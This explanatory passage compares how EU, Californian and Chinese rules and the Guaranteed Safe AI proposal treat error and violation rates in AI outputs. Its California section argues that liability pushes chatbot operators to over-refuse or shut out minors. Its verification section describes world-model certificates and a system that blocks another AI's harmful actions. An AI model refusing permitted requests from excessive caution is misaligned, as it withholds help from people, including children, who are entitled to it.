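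Ten percent may seem a lenient failure rate for content of this kind. But every question in the bank is aimed at one of the risks, so the rate in everyday use is probably much lower. The tolerance also reduces how far the provider has to change the model. Suppose 80% of a model's answers to the test questions are acceptable and a perfect checker is available. The smallest change that raises this share to η is

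η × ln(η / 0.8) + (1 − η) × ln((1 − η) / 0.2)

For η = 0.9, that is 0.037 nats, compared with 0.223 for full compliance. With a real classifier, the difference in quality is probably larger, because the last few violations are the hardest to distinguish from good answers.

### Acceptable risk in the EU

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce risks until the remaining risk is "judged to be acceptable". They must test each system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they define beforehand and that suit its purpose. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", but the Act sets no general error rate for model outputs. Providers must declare the system's level of accuracy in the instructions for use.

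Both articles allow for some remaining errors, so providers can choose a threshold that balances misses against false alarms instead of blocking everything doubtful. How well this protects quality depends on the metric. If 1% of cases are dangerous, a system that labels every case safe is 99% accurate but catches none of the dangerous ones. Buyers would have much better information if providers declared the rates of both misses and false alarms, but Article 15 doesn't prescribe that.

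Neither article applies yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. A language model that ranks job applicants would be covered, but a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because it sometimes gets facts wrong.

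From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also prohibits AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material (EdLaw, *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*). This is the EU rule closest to requiring zero violations. But almost any general image generator has some tiny probability of producing such a picture, so if one picture were enough to ban a system, hardly any of these generators could stay on the market. In practice, the ban presumably has to depend on a system's purpose or safeguards.

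### Protocols and reasonable measures in California

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since 1 January 2026 to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. An operator may not let such a chatbot talk to users without maintaining a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

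The duty is absolute, but it applies to the protocol rather than the output. Anyone can check whether an operator has published a protocol. On a literal reading, one harmful reply doesn't break this part of the law if the protocol exists, although an injured user could argue that the protocol was inadequate. People injured by a violation can claim the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

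For users known to be minors, SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours that the chatbot isn't human, and "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) summarizes the second requirement as preventing chatbots from producing such material, which would be much stricter than requiring reasonable measures.

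On 10 September 2026 the governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. The law repeals these provisions for minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new obligations start on 1 July 2027 (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). That seems to leave six months in which neither the old provisions nor most of the new ones apply, although the suicide protocol for all users remains in force.

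*SB 1119* (full text on GovBuddy, 2026) again requires operators to take "reasonable measures", this time against 14 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. These include encouraging self-harm, simulating romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging breaks and using flattery "disproportionate to the context". Operators must also assess risks before a release and take steps that "reasonably mitigate" them. Larger companies will need independent audits, the first by 2029 for chatbots already on the market.

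Unlike the Chinese standard, Adam's Law sets no limit on refusals. It states that its list of 14 behaviours doesn't prohibit age-appropriate information about abuse, neglect or bullying, but it states no penalty for withholding that information. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for negligent violations and up to $15,000 for intentional ones. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that companies could also face liability for failing to act on a threat of self-harm. A cautious operator therefore has a financial reason to refuse too much.

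An operator can also identify minors and refuse them altogether. Eichen and Leong point out that it then only has to meet the age-check rules and publish how it does so. For some companies this may well be the cheapest way to comply, but children would lose the useful answers along with the harmful ones. Lecher reports, however, that OpenAI supported the law because it combines protections with "continued access to useful AI tools".

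### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

None of these rules requires a proof that a model will behave well. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that powerful AI systems should come with one. The approach needs a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

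Take a system that recommends insulin doses. The world model would predict a patient's blood sugar after each dose, and the specification would set a safe range. The verifier might then prove that

P(blood sugar leaves the safe range, according to the world model) ≤ ε

with ε at, say, one in a million. This is a statistical guarantee about consequences, which differs from a hard guarantee about text. It also resembles the proofs that models now deliver with programs, except that the specification describes a patient instead of a function's result.

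The guarantee is limited by the accuracy of the world model. If the certified risk under the model is at most ε, and the model's predictions differ from the true probabilities by a total variation distance of δ, the true risk can be as high as ε + δ. If δ is 1%, a certificate for a risk of one in a million only guarantees that the true risk is at most about 1%. δ has to be estimated from observations, because a proof within the model can't show how far the model is from reality.

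Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs apply to symbols, while the dangers that worry people most involve biology, human behaviour and whole societies, which nobody can model or measure precisely enough. It is also hard to specify what to prove. "Causes no serious harm" has no agreed mathematical definition, and a narrower definition can omit what matters. Dafny, for example, has verified programs whose specifications were almost empty.

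Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors, answered the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Supporters of the approach accept that the guarantee is relative to a model, but reply that the model need not be complete, because it can represent its own uncertainty and be conservative. They propose starting with narrow engineering problems. They also argue that the usual alternative, testing a system and hoping the results carry over, rests on assumptions that are harder to inspect.

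The reply is reasonable for an insulin pump or a power grid but much less convincing for a general chatbot, whose effects depend on what millions of readers do next. A cautious verifier is also an incomplete checker, because it has to reject more good actions as the world model allows for more uncertainty.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took up the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple designed. Yoshua Bengio, another co-author, founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop a system that estimates the probability that another AI's proposed action will cause harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. An estimate is easier to obtain than a proof, but it can be wrong, as a classifier can.

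Progress has been clearest on the verifier, as the recent proofs for *VeriContest* show. These proofs weaken the argument that proofs themselves would remain the obstacle, but they do little to improve the world model or the specification.

### Where a law can demand zero violations

A legal demand for zero violations is practical if ordinary software can produce or check what the law requires. For example, a program can display the reminders in SB 243 every three hours without involving the language model, so the quality of the model's text doesn't suffer. A complete checker can likewise enforce a required format, as long as the program handles refusals and cut-off outputs separately.

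Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to mark synthetic content in a machine-readable way, and since 2 December 2026 this has also applied to systems that were already on the market. One such mark is a provenance field, which records where a text or image came from. Software can attach this field to every file it sends, so a law could require every output to be marked when it leaves the provider's system. A law couldn't require the same of every copy in circulation, because the field may be lost when someone copies the text or takes a screenshot. Article 50 therefore requires robust marking only as far as is technically feasible.

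A system can keep every exact string on a fixed word list out of its outputs. China's reference methods call for a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, and the standard requires AI that runs on a user's own device to review its outputs with technologies of this kind. It doesn't require that listed words never appear. Such a ban would block harmless sentences that contain a listed word, which could push a provider over the 5% limit on refusals, and users could still get the same content in other words.

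Truth is different because no program can check an arbitrary claim. A legislature could instead require every factual statement to be an exact quotation from an approved register, with the entry's date. Software can enforce that rule perfectly, but the rule guarantees only that the quotation is exact, so the system would repeat any error in the register. It also couldn't state any fact the register leaves out. That may suit a service that reports company addresses, but it would rule out most of what people ask a chatbot. The State Administration for Market Regulation requires only that providers work to reduce errors, which is probably the most a rule for general chatbots can require without specifying an error rate.

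Requiring zero harmful outputs would in effect require fixed replies or no service. People can disagree about whether a compliment to a lonely teenager is disproportionate, so the set of outputs to exclude isn't settled. Adam's Law partly addresses this problem by also regulating things a program can measure. By default, it limits a child to one hour of chatbot use at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change the setting. A timer can enforce both limits without exception, but it will cut off helpful conversations as well as harmful ones.
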